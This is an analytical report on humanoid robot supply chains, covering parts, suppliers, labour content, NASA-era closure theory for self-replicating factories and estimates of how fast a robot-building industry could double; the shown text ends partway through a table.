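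Few roller screws are made for humanoids. MarketPublishers estimates that the world made about 15,700 in 2025 and could have made 19,000. China built 12,800 humanoids that year, about 90% of the world total, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI*. That works out to just over one screw per robot worldwide, so most of the robots probably had none. At an assumed ten screws per robot, the 2025 capacity would supply 1,900 robots, or just over six weeks of production at a plant building 300 a week.

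Japan and Germany have traditionally led in these parts. Cheung (2025), in *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware*, put the Japanese company Harmonic Drive Systems at about 85% of the world market for harmonic reducers in 2023. Cheung also gave a Chinese rival, Leaderdrive, 15% and several smaller firms up to 5% each. These shares add up to more than 100%, probably because they come from different market reports, so they are only a rough guide. For precision bearings, McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* puts China's share at 40%, Japan's at 25% and Germany's at 20%.

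A similar problem affects a widely repeated figure for ball screws, which use rolling balls instead of threaded rollers. MERICS wrote that Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK provide 90% of the special ball screws for precise positioning in robotics. Cheung applies the 90% only to the high end of the Chinese market. Cheung's narrower claim is safer to use, and Chinese firms are catching up even in that segment.

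### Tesla's suppliers in China and Taiwan

Tesla designs its own actuators for Optimus, but several Asian companies help make them. Tuopu, a car-parts maker in Ningbo, China, has worked with Tesla on linear, rotary and hand actuators and said its production base for them was ready, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Tesla Suppliers Pare Gains After Denying Knowledge of Optimus Factory Checks*. Tesla engineers are regularly at Tuopu's Ningbo factory. Another Chinese company, Sanhua, said it was developing joint actuators for a major client it did not name.

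Cheung reports that a third Chinese company, Shuanghuan, supplies reducers for Optimus. Two Taiwanese companies, Mirle Automation and Asia Optical, were expected to join the supply chain, according to a Taiwanese press report on harmonic reducers and joint modules that Zafar (2026) describes in *Tesla's Optimus Humanoid Robot Mass Production Nears As Taiwanese Suppliers Gear Up*.

These reports vary in quality. Tuopu's statement is good evidence of joint development, but it doesn't show how many actuators Tesla has ordered. In September 2026 a Chinese newspaper reported that a Tesla team had come to Ningbo to inspect suppliers before mass production, and shares in Tuopu and Sanhua jumped. Both companies then said they knew nothing about new inspections. Suppliers' share prices rise on such rumours, so a report that names a part and gives a delivered quantity is stronger evidence than a report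 of a visit.

*Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) lists joints, hands, motors, power electronics, circuit boards and sensors among the parts that Tesla had to redesign. A supplier can't make such a part until Tesla has designed it and the supplier has built tools for it. Each later change may require new tools. Lambert reports that some suppliers could not maintain quality as volumes rose in summer 2026.

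US policy runs counter to Tesla's purchases from foreign suppliers. In July 2026 the US communications regulator announced plans to restrict imports of new foreign-made humanoids, according to TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026). Restricting imports of finished robots would protect American makers from Chinese competitors but would not supply them with gears or magnets.

### Computer chips

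Chinese humanoid makers depend on foreign suppliers for chips. Most humanoid makers buy their main computer ready-made, usually from the American company Nvidia's Jetson series, while Tesla adapts the computer from its cars. According to MERICS, UBTech, Unitree, EngineAI and two other Chinese companies were among the first to receive Nvidia's latest version. American export controls have so far focused on data-centre chips, but MERICS thinks that could change as robot computers become more powerful.

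Nvidia designs its chips but doesn't manufacture them. Its engineers describe the circuits in specialised software, which turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors and checks the layout for faults. A wafer maker melts extremely pure silicon, pulls it into a single large crystal and slices it into discs. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, builds the circuits on these wafers. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, a lithography tool projects a pattern onto it, and other tools etch the exposed areas or add new material. The plant repeats this for dozens of layers over several months. A packaging plant then cuts the wafer into chips, mounts each one on a base with electrical connections, and tests it.

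The finest patterns on chips require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes lithography tools that use it. Each tool produces the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss then focus the light. Each tool has about 100,000 parts, ten times as many as Optimus.

A robot also needs simpler chips throughout its body. Every actuator has a controller and power transistors that switch the current to the motor, and every camera and joint sensor has its own chips. Companies such as Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Texas Instruments now offer chips for humanoids, so a robot maker has a choice of suppliers. But losing the supply of a cheap motor controller could stop production, just as losing the supply of the main computer could, at least until engineers redesigned and tested the circuit board.

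In a modern chip plant, small vehicles on overhead rails move wafers between tools, so people rarely carry them. Technicians service the tools, process engineers look for the causes of defects, and other workers supply the gases and chemicals. Chip design also takes a lot of skilled work, but people do it at desks, and software already does much of it.

### Battery cells

The battery is the easiest of these inputs to obtain. Electric cars have created a large battery industry, led by companies such as CATL in China, LG Energy Solution and Samsung SDI in South Korea, and Panasonic in Japan. Assuming each humanoid carries a 2 kilowatt-hour battery, a million robots would need 2 gigawatt-hours of cells. Tesla's energy storage output for the third quarter of 2026 was nearly seven times that.

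A battery cell has two electrodes. The negative one is usually made mostly of graphite, and the positive one is a lithium compound with metals such as nickel or iron. Mines and chemical plants produce these materials as powders. At the cell factory, mixers turn each powder into a paste, and coating machines spread it on a long sheet of metal foil, copper for the negative electrode and aluminium for the positive. Ovens dry the sheets and rollers compress them. Other machines cut the sheets, stack or wind them with a thin separator in between, weld on the contacts, add a liquid that carries the charge, and seal the cell. The factory then charges the cell slowly for the first time and stores it for days or weeks to check whether it loses voltage.

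Machines do nearly all of this in a large factory. Workers replace worn blades, clear torn foil, clean the coating machines, and investigate faults that may not show up until the cells have been in storage. A battery pack plant like Figure's does only the last part of the work.

The weak point in the battery supply chain is the materials. Minerals make up about a quarter of a cell's cost, according to the IEA, and only a handful of companies outside China supply key equipment for making battery-grade graphite. Krishnan reports in the mining publication Skillings that more than $300 billion of battery manufacturing is exposed to graphite shortages. Such a shortage would hurt humanoid makers as well as carmakers, but humanoid makers need so few cells that they could probably outbid the carmakers.

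### Moulds, dies and machine tools

Most of a robot's parts get their shape from a tool. Figure's steel moulds form parts in seconds, but making a mould takes much longer. A toolmaker designs it so that the plastic or metal fills every corner and the finished part comes out cleanly. Machines cut the steel, and an electrical spark erodes the corners that a cutter can't reach. Someone then polishes the surface, makes trial parts and measures them, and often has to correct the mould several times.

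The labour of making moulds can be large or negligible per robot, depending on how many robots are made with them. As an invented example, suppose a robot has 100 moulded parts, each from its own mould, and each mould takes 1,000 hours of labour to make. The full set takes 100,000 hours. Spread over 1,000 robots, that is 100 hours per robot, about as much as all the labour a humanoid plant puts into each one. Over 100,000 robots, it falls to one hour. The figure can rise again if a new model needs new moulds.

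The machine tools that cut moulds and gears have their own supply chain, so a robot maker that checks only where its gears are made could miss a dependence on imported machines. China has made more progress in producing precision parts than in producing the machines that make them. Cheung gives the example of RV reducers, heavy-duty gears used in joints such as the hip. The chief scientist of a Chinese manufacturer said that over 80% of these reducers are made in China, but the country imports around 90% of the equipment for making them, mostly from Japan.

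Machine tools also contain many of the same parts as robots. A grinding machine needs bearings and screws to move its wheel precisely, motors with strong magnets to drive it, and chips to control it. Making those screws requires an earlier grinding machine. The best machine tools are more accurate than the machines that cut their parts, partly because skilled workers scrape the sliding surfaces flat by hand, using dye to find high spots a few thousandths of a millimetre tall.

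Grinding and cutting tools contain hard materials such as synthetic diamond and must be replaced as they wear out. In 2024, China generally prohibited exports of these superhard materials to the United States, along with gallium, germanium and antimony. It has suspended that ban until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). No superhard material ends up in the robot, but a shortage could still affect a humanoid plant because the plant's suppliers use diamond tools to slice magnets and silicon wafers.

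### What Digit's cost shows about human work

The costs Agility has disclosed for Digit allow a comparison between work inside the plant and everything the plant buys. According to Sankar's reading of Agility's filing, one Digit costs about $150,000 to build at commercial launch. Agility's target is $75,000 at 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 at 10,000 a year. The table compares these costs with the earlier estimate of 100 hours of plant labour per robot, at an assumed $40 an hour including benefits.

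| Digits built a year | Build cost per robot | 100 hours of plant labour | Labour as a share of build cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | $150,000 | $4,000 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | $75,000 | $4,000 | 5.3% |
| 10,000 | $30,000 | $4,000 | 13.3% |

Sankar describes the build costs as a bill of materials, which covers only parts, so plant labour may be an additional cost. If so, labour's share of the total would be slightly lower, between 2.6% and 11.8%. The first row probably understates labour, because the 100 hours come from Agility's staffing plan for a full factory, and workers at a plant that makes a few dozen robots a year are likely to be much slower. If each robot took 300 hours at launch, labour would cost $12,000, or 8% of the build cost. Only the last row matches the conditions behind the 100-hour estimate, and even there Agility would spend more than seven times as much on parts as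 on plant labour.

Using a cheaper part can therefore save more money than removing all workers from the plant. According to China Daily's *Ningbo innovation cuts robot joint costs* (2026), the Chinese company Shuanglin began mass-producing a planetary roller screw at 499 yuan ($71) in January 2026, while similar parts cost more than 5,000 yuan (about $710) on the international market. A robot with ten such screws would cost about $6,400 less, provided Shuanglin's screws last as long. Removing all 100 hours of plant labour would save $4,000.

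Making the parts also takes human work, both at the suppliers and at the companies they buy from. If half of a $150,000 parts bill eventually went to wages at $40 an hour, it would pay for 1,875 hours, nearly 19 times the labour in the plant. A $30,000 bill would pay for 375 hours. The wage share and hourly rate are both assumptions, and many suppliers are in countries with much lower wages, so the true number of hours could be several times higher. On any reasonable assumptions, most of the human work in a humanoid is done before the parts reach the robot factory.

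Each robot requires more work after it leaves the factory. Agility expects to spend about $15,000 to deliver and install each Digit and another $15,000 a year on software and maintenance. It assumes a robot lasts five years, so the total is $90,000, much of which must pay for technicians and engineers. Even if robots could assemble other robots perfectly, people would still do most of this work.

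Cost is a poor guide to the exact number of hours, though, because the price of a part also includes profit, energy, interest and the cost of machines, and a new supplier may sell below cost to win customers. We can't tell from Agility's $30,000 target whether the saving would come from less work, cheaper materials or harder bargaining. Much of it would probably come from spreading design, tooling and set-up over more robots, which reduces the human work in each one.

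Cost is an even worse guide to how badly a factory needs something. Tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*, yet carmakers had to stop production in 2025 when they couldn't get magnets. Human work can also be cheap but necessary. A technician who spends an hour a month on a furnace adds almost nothing to the price of a magnet, but the furnace would eventually stop without that work.

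### Suppliers that are already highly automated

Many parts of the supply chain are more automated than the robot plants, so the work done outside those plants is not all human labour. Chip plants and large battery-cell factories run with little manual handling. Rare-earth separation is a continuous process that operators can largely control from a screen, and moulding machines, like FANUC's machine shops, can make parts for hours with nobody present. If automation could also remove the remaining human work, the long supply chain would be much less of an obstacle to building robots without people.

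The number of hours left can be very small. In an invented example, a chip plant has 2,000 workers who each work 160 hours a month, and it finishes 20,000 wafers a month with 200 good chips on each. That is 16 hours of labour per wafer, but less than five minutes per chip. A robot with 100 such chips would contain only eight hours of the plant's labour. This supports the view that upstream automation is already extensive, at least for mass-produced products.

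Automation is much less advanced for parts made in low volumes. McKinsey found little of it in the making of six-axis force sensors, which measure push and twist in every direction and help a robot control its grip. Each sensor needs careful calibration, and no large industry such as carmaking has given suppliers a reason to automate the work. Mould polishing and the hand-scraping of machine tools are similar. Higher volumes would probably lead companies to automate some of these jobs, as happened with battery cells.

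In the automated plants, people mostly do the work that arises when something changes or goes wrong. Staff replace worn parts, clear blocked pipes, take samples when an instrument seems unreliable, and adjust the process when a new batch of material behaves differently. They also install new equipment, and construction crews build the plants. A robot that could do one of these jobs in a cell factory might be little help in a magnet plant, where the machines, dangers and faults are different.

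Repair will probably be harder to automate than diagnosis, as with faults in a finished robot. When a lithography tool breaks down, technicians in clean-room suits have to open it, reach the faulty module without contaminating the optics, replace the module and realign the machine. ASML keeps engineers at or near its customers' plants for this work.

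## Measuring how much of itself a robot industry could make

Even if robots could assemble humanoids, service magnet furnaces and repair lithography tools, their industry would still depend on people if people made its bearings. Closure accounts for all such dependences by measuring the share of its own needs that a production system makes itself. Most of the theory comes from engineers who wanted to build factories on the Moon. They had good reason to work out which parts a factory could make itself, because every other part would have to come by rocket. A factory on Earth can order the parts it lacks.

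### Matter, energy and information

In the summer of 1980, NASA brought engineers and academics together in Santa Clara, California, where one team spent about ten weeks studying factories that copy themselves. The published report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), divides closure into three requirements. Matter closure means the system can obtain, shape and join every material it is made of. Energy closure means it can generate enough power for this work, in the right form. Information closure means it can direct all the work itself, so a lunar factory controlled from Earth lacks it even if the factory makes all its own parts.

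The team also distinguished three tests: whether the system can make every kind of part, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. Suppose an industry of 10,000 humanoids has to double, and each robot needs 30 gear sets. If the industry has a machine that grinds gears, it passes the first test for that part. Doubling takes 300,000 gear sets, so the industry fails the second test if it has steel for only 200,000. If it has enough steel but its grinder finishes only 100 sets a day, the job takes more than eight years. If robots last five years, they wear out faster than the industry can replace them, so it fails the third test and shrinks.

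An engineer can close a gap by adding a machine that makes the missing part, but that machine has its own parts, some of which need further machines. Freitas and Gilbreath worked out when the list of parts stops growing. If each kind of part adds one or more new kinds on average, the list grows for ever. If each adds half a new kind, a list of 1,000 kinds gains 500, then 250, and so on, and ends at 2,000. At 0.9 new kinds, it ends at 10,000. The list can end, because existing machines in the world economy, run by people, make all the new ones. Nobody knew in 1980 how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

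### Why a share by weight can mislead

Studies before 1980 found that some kinds of space manufacturing could reach 90–96% closure. Engineers called the remaining 4–10% "vitamin parts", because a factory would need small amounts of them but couldn't easily make them. They included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Vitamin parts are light, so they barely affect closure measured by weight. Suppose a 60-kilogram humanoid contains 600 grams of chips, and an industry makes everything else. Its closure is 99% by weight, but it can't finish any robots if the chips stop coming. Its closure would be lower by cost, because chips are expensive for their weight, and different again by hours of work.

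Measuring by weight suited NASA because the cost of a launch depends on weight. For an industry on Earth, the difficulty of making or replacing each missing item matters more, and no single percentage shows that.

### NASA's self-copying lunar factory

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts an estimate from around that time that explains why NASA was interested. By this estimate, 100 tonnes of machinery on the Moon would need 6,000 years to produce a million tonnes of solar cells if it made nothing else, but less than 20 years if it also copied itself.

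The 1980 team considered two designs. The first, which von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980) had worked out in a NASA technical report, was a complete factory that would build more complete factories. One section would turn lunar soil into bars, sheets and ingots, and a second would turn these into parts. The parts would go either to a production line for useful goods or to a "universal constructor", a group of fixed and mobile machines that would build the next factory. In one version, each factory would build three copies and then switch to making goods, which would give 40 factories after three generations. To achieve energy closure, each factory would make solar panels for its own copies, because a nuclear power station would have been heavy and hard to copy.

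The second design was a "seed" of about 100 tonnes (the team's estimates ranged from 63 to 146) that would unpack itself into a disc 120 metres across and grow outwards. Mining robots would dig soil around the edge, chemical plants would extract the useful elements, and casting machines and lasers would make parts for assembly robots to put together. The seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

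This seed was meant to import nothing after landing, not even chips, because it included an electronics plant. But that plant is the weakest part of the estimate. The team put its mass at 3 tonnes in one place and 7 in another, and the total of 63 to 146 tonnes adds up only if the plant is left out. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, the appendix on making parts, assumes that the whole seed has about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. One ASML lithography tool has a tenth as many parts, and a modern chip plant needs many other tools. Chips were much simpler in 1980, but a few tonnes still looks very optimistic for a plant that has to make the factory's computers.

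The team tested the speed of its casting robot. To make a million parts a year at 100 per batch, the robot would have to finish a batch every 52 minutes, or a mould about every 30 seconds. That seemed feasible for simple shapes. The team did not show that the factory could make every part, because listing them all would have taken tens of thousands of hours. It argued instead that most machines consist of the same types of parts (bolts, shafts, springs and tubes) and that the factory could make every type. This argument is reasonable for a mining robot's frame but poor for its bearings and sensors.

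The team treated the chemistry more thoroughly. They listed the materials the factory would need, added the chemicals for producing them, then the chemicals for producing those, and continued until nothing new appeared. The final list had 18 elements, 12 minerals or groups of minerals, and 11 other chemicals. To produce everything on it, the factory would have to process 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of new factory. Most of that soil would go towards the last few per cent, since 2 to 14 kilograms was enough for more than 90% closure. The team concluded that it might well be cheaper to make 90–95% on the Moon and import the rest.

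### Raising closure in stages, or keeping people in charge

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposed landing a much smaller set of machines on the Moon, one that could not copy itself. The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes three humanoid robots, which people on Earth control remotely to do assembly and maintenance. It builds a second generation of machines from poor alloys, and these weigh 2.5 times as much for the same work. Later generations improve, roughly as industry did from the 1700s onwards, until the sixth makes everything it needs. The share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90% in the third generation to 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and 100% in the sixth. In the paper's model, reaching the sixth generation takes about 20 years and 12 tonnes of cargo from Earth, or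 41 tonnes if the industry grows as fast as it can.

Electronics make up only about 5% of the weight of the first set, so an industry that made everything else would have 95% closure. In the model, that isn't enough, because if the chips always come from Earth, the weight of chips to launch grows exponentially with the industry, and launching them becomes unaffordable within a few decades.

Metzger and colleagues wrote that the 1980 plan did not attempt full closure. That is unfair to the seed design, though it does describe what the earlier team thought would be cheaper. The newer plan's advance is that it proceeds in stages, so it doesn't need a complete factory at the start. It still needs a way to make chips, and for that the group relied on a forecast that, after a couple of decades of progress, a lithography machine would be no harder for a robot on the Moon to build than for a person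 on Earth. Their spreadsheet tracks mass, power and production time, so it can show that such machines would be worth having but not that robots could build them.

*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) proposes a factory without full closure. This "guided" factory would make simple machines and parts from local materials and import its most complicated machinery from Earth. People would run it on site or, for a factory on the Moon, from computers on Earth. Shubov thought a fully independent factory might be centuries away. A guided one avoids the two hardest problems, chips and autonomy, but doubling its size with the same design would require about twice the crew and twice the imports. Of the three lunar plans, this is the most like a robot industry on Earth, which would also start with human managers and bought chips.

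### RepRap, a printer that prints some of its own parts

All these factories exist only on paper, but RepRap, a 3D printer with freely available plans, has been built. It makes objects from melted plastic, including the plastic parts of another RepRap. Its developers have usually said it can print about half of its own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. The owner has to buy the plastic, motors, electronics, metal rods and heated nozzle, and assemble the printer by hand. The next step would be to print motors and electronics, according to *Are self replicating machines feasible*.

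Whether nuts and bolts are counted makes a large difference to the printed share. Suppose a printer has 150 fasteners and 100 other parts, 50 of which are printed. The printed share is 50% without the fasteners but only 20% with them. The share by weight would probably be lower still, since motors and steel rods are heavier than plastic brackets.

RepRap also has no energy closure, because it runs on mains electricity, and little information closure, because a person assembles each copy. Owners could still make many copies cheaply because shops sold everything the printer couldn't make, so partial closure can be very useful while outside supplies last.

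### The ceiling that outside supplies set

A little algebra shows how much partial closure is worth. Let X be everything that goes into a system's output in a year, and let c be the share of it that the system makes itself. The outside world has to supply the rest, which is (1 − c)X. If it can supply only a fixed amount S each year, then (1 − c)X = S, so

X = S/(1 − c)

With no closure, output equals the outside supply. At 90% closure it is 10 times the supply, and at 99% it is 100 times, so going from 90% to 99% multiplies output by 10, just as going from zero to 90% does. At 99.9% output is 1,000 times the supply, and the ceiling disappears only at 100%.

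If the industry makes less than 100% of itself and the outside supply is fixed, output can grow quickly at first but then has to stop at S/(1 − c). The number of robots in use levels off a few years later, when new ones only replace those that wear out. At 100,000 robots a year and a working life of five years, the fleet would stop growing at 500,000. If the outside supply grows by 10% a year, output can also grow by 10% a year, but no faster for long, even if the industry makes 99% of itself.

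Engineers can postpone this by raising closure as the industry grows. But for output to double every year with a fixed supply from outside, they would have to halve the outside share every year. A share that started at 10% would have to fall to about 0.01% after ten years. The industry might achieve the early halvings by making its own brackets and housings, but for the later ones it would have to make its own chips and measuring instruments.

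A one-time supply of imported parts also limits how many robots an industry can make. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) describes robots that turn an asteroid into a space station. A single rocket brings four robots and several thousand circuit boards. The robots make legs, frames and covers from the asteroid and install some of the boards in each new robot. In the simulation, the population eventually reaches 3,000 robots and more than 23,500 simpler machines that need no boards. When the boards run out, the robots can still make simple machines but no more robots. Jensen accepts this limit because the aim is to build one space station, but an industry meant to keep growing would need more boards delivered.

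The formula treats all outside supplies as interchangeable, which makes its results optimistic. If an industry can buy enough chips for 50,000 robots a year but enough magnets for only 20,000, it can build only 20,000.

### The same ceiling applied to human work

Human labour can also be the outside supply, in which case S is the number of hours people can work each year and c is the share of the work that machines do. Suppose people can provide 1 million hours a year, and each robot takes 100 hours of work in total.

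| Share of the work automated | Human hours per robot | Robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Planners considered such factors decades ago. Freitas and Zachary (1981) described a Japanese government study from the 1970s of a factory in which 10 people would do the work of about 750, cutting labour by about 98.7% and raising output per worker about 75-fold. FANUC's plan for its robot factory in 1980 was more modest, with less than a tenth of the usual workforce, or a factor of more than ten. Both figures were targets and covered only the people inside the plant.

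The result depends heavily on whether the measure covers only the robot factory or also the suppliers that make the parts. On the earlier wage assumptions, the parts of a Digit at launch might contain about 1,875 hours of human work, compared with about 100 hours in Agility's plant. If robots took over every job in the plant, they would remove only 5% of the total. The same number of human hours across the whole supply chain could then produce about 5% more robots. Even at Agility's target cost for 10,000 robots a year, where the parts might contain 375 hours, automating the plant would raise output by only 27%.

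The limit on output may still be very high. A million hours is only a year's work for 500 people. If 500,000 people worked in the industry and each robot took one hour of human work across the entire supply chain, they could make a billion robots a year. An industry could become enormous without full closure, as long as enough people could do the remaining jobs. Particular skills are likely to be in short supply, since a retrained assembler can't quickly replace an engineer who repairs lithography tools.

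### Where today's humanoid plants stand

The 1980 team proposed four increasingly difficult demonstrations on Earth, which can be used as a scale for today's plants. In Phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts and modules, copies its program into it and switches it on. The copy must then do the same, to prove that it can also replicate. In Phase B, the robot also builds other useful products. In Phase C, it receives only metal bars, sheets and similar stock, so it has to make all the parts, including those of the machines that make parts. In Phase D, it starts from ore and soil.

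No humanoid maker has publicly shown a robot passing Phase A. The humanoids at Liuzhou only carry and load parts, and the machines on XPeng's automated line are not IRONs and do not build more of themselves. FANUC is further along, because its arms help assemble arms and its machine shops cut parts unattended at night, which is part of Phase C. People still look after those shops, and other companies make the steel.

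Freitas and Gilbreath also imagined a row of robots that are complete except for a fuse. The first robot plugs a fuse into its neighbour, which then starts to work, so in a sense the first has reproduced. But nearly all the difficulty lies in building the robots, which somebody else has already done. A plant where humanoids carry bought parts to human assemblers is close to this end of the scale.

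The BotQ, RoboFab and Liuzhou factories have low matter closure, because they mostly assemble parts they buy, and no known energy closure. Their information closure is uneven. Control software is easy to copy into a new robot, a job that required a whole unit in von Neumann's copying machine, but people still design the robots, plan the production lines and deal with faults.

A percentage for how much of itself a robot industry could make would suggest more precision than the published data supports. Calculating one would require a list of every part and every machine used to make the parts, with the weight or cost and the maker of each, and no humanoid company has published such a list. A company that announced "80% closure" could be counting modules it assembles from bought parts as its own, just as an automation rate can leave out steps that are hard to automate.

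### Whether a simpler robot would help

The lunar studies give good evidence that simpler designs raise closure. A factory built from the 84 elements that American industry uses would have to process 2,984 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of factory, 66 times as much as the 18-element version. It might take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because some of the elements are so rare on the Moon. The 1980 team found substitutes for many of the rare elements. For example, sulphuric acid plants often use platinum or vanadium to speed up the reaction, but iron oxide or a ceramic also works.

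The team also cut the number of manufacturing methods from the roughly 300 it counted in wide use to four, which it thought would be enough for most parts except electronics: casting in plaster, depositing metal vapour, drawing out fibres and cutting with lasers. It advised designers to ask for no more accuracy than a part needs. For a humanoid, this approach might mean weaker magnets without rare earths, gears made to looser tolerances, and two or three types of actuator instead of the more than ten that Figure makes.

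These changes make machines heavier or less capable. Shubov compared two engines for a 10-megawatt power station in space. The station would weigh 11 kilograms per kilowatt with a turbine and 21 with a Stirling engine, which is much easier to make. Extra weight is a bigger problem for a humanoid than for a power station, because the humanoid has to carry it. Heavier arms need stronger motors, which add more weight and drain the battery faster.

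Chips are the hardest to simplify. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?*, a 2022 conference paper, concludes that making transistors on the Moon is not feasible and proposes vacuum tubes instead. A robot's main computer has billions of transistors, and a billion tubes of even one cubic centimetre each would fill 1,000 cubic metres. The paper suggests replacing the general-purpose processor with neural-network circuits, which could be much smaller, but tubes seem unlikely to run the learned control that humanoids need for assembly.

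A robot also has to be able to build another one. IRON's hands account for more than half of its possible movements, so replacing them with simple grippers would remove many of its smallest parts and make it easier to copy. But the robot would then probably be unable to route the cables in its own arms. People would have to do that job, and closure measured in hours of work would fall again.

Jensen's plan suggests a better compromise, with a few capable robots and simpler machines around them. The asteroid robots need modern circuit boards, but most of the other equipment could have been made in a 19th-century workshop. On Earth, fixed machines could do most of the cutting, casting and fastening, while robots with good hands handled the awkward jobs. The industry would still need chips for those robots, though fewer than if every machine were a humanoid.

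Humanoid makers have little reason to try this, because they compete on price and performance, and a better part from a supplier usually helps with both. Some of their simplifications add to what a self-copying industry would have to make. Figure's merging of parts and switch to moulding made each robot easier to assemble, but every new shape needed a steel mould and the machines to cut it.

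## Estimating how fast robots that build robots could multiply

If robots could do every job in their own supply chain, from mining ore to repairing lithography tools, closure would be complete. Each new robot would still take work to make, as would the factories, mines and power stations behind it. Two formulas give a rough doubling time for such an industry. One is based on the hours robots can work, and the other on the plant they need. Every input is an assumption, and some could be wrong by a factor of five, so the formulas are most useful for identifying which inputs matter.

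### The labour limit

Let h be the useful hours a robot works in a year, L its labour content in hours over the whole supply chain, and T its working life in years. If robots do nothing but make robots, each one makes h/L new robots a year, while a share 1/T of the stock wears out:

growth rate = h/L − 1/T

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ growth rate (ln 2 is about 0.693)

Suppose a robot works 4,000 hours a year (h), takes 1,000 hours of robot labor to build (L) and lasts 5 years (T). Each robot then builds four others a year, while a fifth of all robots wear out. The number of robots grows at a continuous rate of 3.8 a year, doubling every 2.2 months.

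A useful hour is the work a person does in an hour, so a robot that runs for 8,000 hours at half a person's pace supplies 4,000 useful hours. The 1,000 hours of labour content fall between the earlier rough estimates for Agility's Digit, which were nearly 2,000 hours at its launch cost and about 475 at Agility's target cost.

| Useful hours a year (h) | Labour content in hours (L) | Working life in years (T) | Doubling time |
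|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 2.2 months |
| 1,360 | 1,000 | 5 | 7 months |
| 4,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 14 months |
| 1,360 | 5,000 | 5 | 9.6 years |
| 1,360 | 1,000 | 1 | 23 months |
| 1,360 | 1,000 | 0.5 | None: the stock shrinks |

The 1,360 hours a year is the rate at which Figure 02 ran at BMW. In the last row, a robot works only 680 hours before it wears out, less than the 1,000 it takes to replace it. Growth is slow when a robot's lifetime hours barely exceed the hours needed to replace it, so a moderate change in one input can lengthen the doubling time from months to years. If each robot in the second row also needed 500 hours of repairs a year from other robots, the doubling time would rise from 7 months to nearly 13.

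### The capital limit

Robots also need something to work with. Call all the factories, machines, mines and power stations "plant", and suppose that $1 of yearly output needs $3 of plant. If the industry reinvests all its output and 7% of the plant wears out each year, then

growth rate = 1/3 − 0.07 = 0.263 a year

and the plant doubles every 2.6 years. With $2 of plant per $1 of output, it would double in 1.6 years. If people consumed half the output and the plant still cost $3, doubling would take 7.2 years.

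The slower limit determines overall growth because a robot with no machine to run or ore to dig adds nothing. At the rates in the two main examples, there would be 45 times as many robots after a year but only 1.3 times as much plant, so most of the robots would stand idle. Their owners would do better to build fewer robots and more plant.

Robots and plant must both come out of the same output, which makes growth a little slower than either formula gives. If labour costs $30 an hour and makes up half the cost of production, a $30,000 robot that works 4,000 useful hours a year supports $240,000 of yearly output. Each $1 of yearly output therefore needs 12.5 cents' worth of robots on top of the $3 of plant. Including the robots and their wear lengthens the doubling time from 2.6 to 2.8 years. Cheaper factories would therefore speed up growth much more than cheaper robots would.

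### Estimates from factory building times and robot earnings

In a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse make two estimates that roughly match these limits. New power stations and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, not counting the time for permits. They suppose that each automated factory could build another in two years, and that three quarters of the factories do this while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years and doubles in about 2.5 years.

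MacAskill and Moorhouse's other estimate starts from what a robot could earn. A robot that works nearly all the time puts in about five times an employee's hours, so in a job that pays $50,000 a year it could earn $250,000. If it costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it pays for itself in under six months. They consider this estimate cautious because outside investors would add money to the robots' earnings.

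This estimate is probably optimistic as a doubling time. The earnings depend on today's wages, which would fall as robots became plentiful, and on existing workplaces having room for robots. The $100,000 price also assumes somebody has already built the robot factory.

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar tried to account for the factories missing from the earnings estimate. Their version of that estimate gives a doubling time of five months before corrections. Companies normally spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years of production. If the robots have to double in one year, companies have to recover the cost of new factories in that year, so the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. Building a factory in weeks instead of a year or two would cost more still. These corrections raise the doubling time to one or two years. Davidson and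 Hadshar then reduce it to about a year or less, arguing that AI would replace the expensive human planning that goes into a robot.

Davidson and Hadshar also estimated the capital limit directly. American manufacturers used about $2.08 of physical capital for each dollar of value they added in 2022, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. They shorten this to a year or less because AI might run the factories two to four times as productively. That adjustment is their judgement, and the starting figure covers only manufacturing, not the mines and power stations that supply it. Elsewhere in the note they put the first doublings at "a few years", which seems to fit their evidence better.

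### An estimate from the whole supply chain

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, covered the mines and power stations as well in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026. He started with US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and added data on how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out. He then calculated which mix of industries could grow fastest if they reinvested everything and robots did all the work, with no other change in technology. Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine, also worked out the mathematics for this.

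In the fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1.1% of output today to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Robots make up only 1.4%. This economy builds almost no houses or shops, which hold a lot of capital but don't help to make machines, so it can double in less than the 2.6 years in the simple example.

The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

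| Assumption added | Plant used as much as now | Plant staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Robot labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
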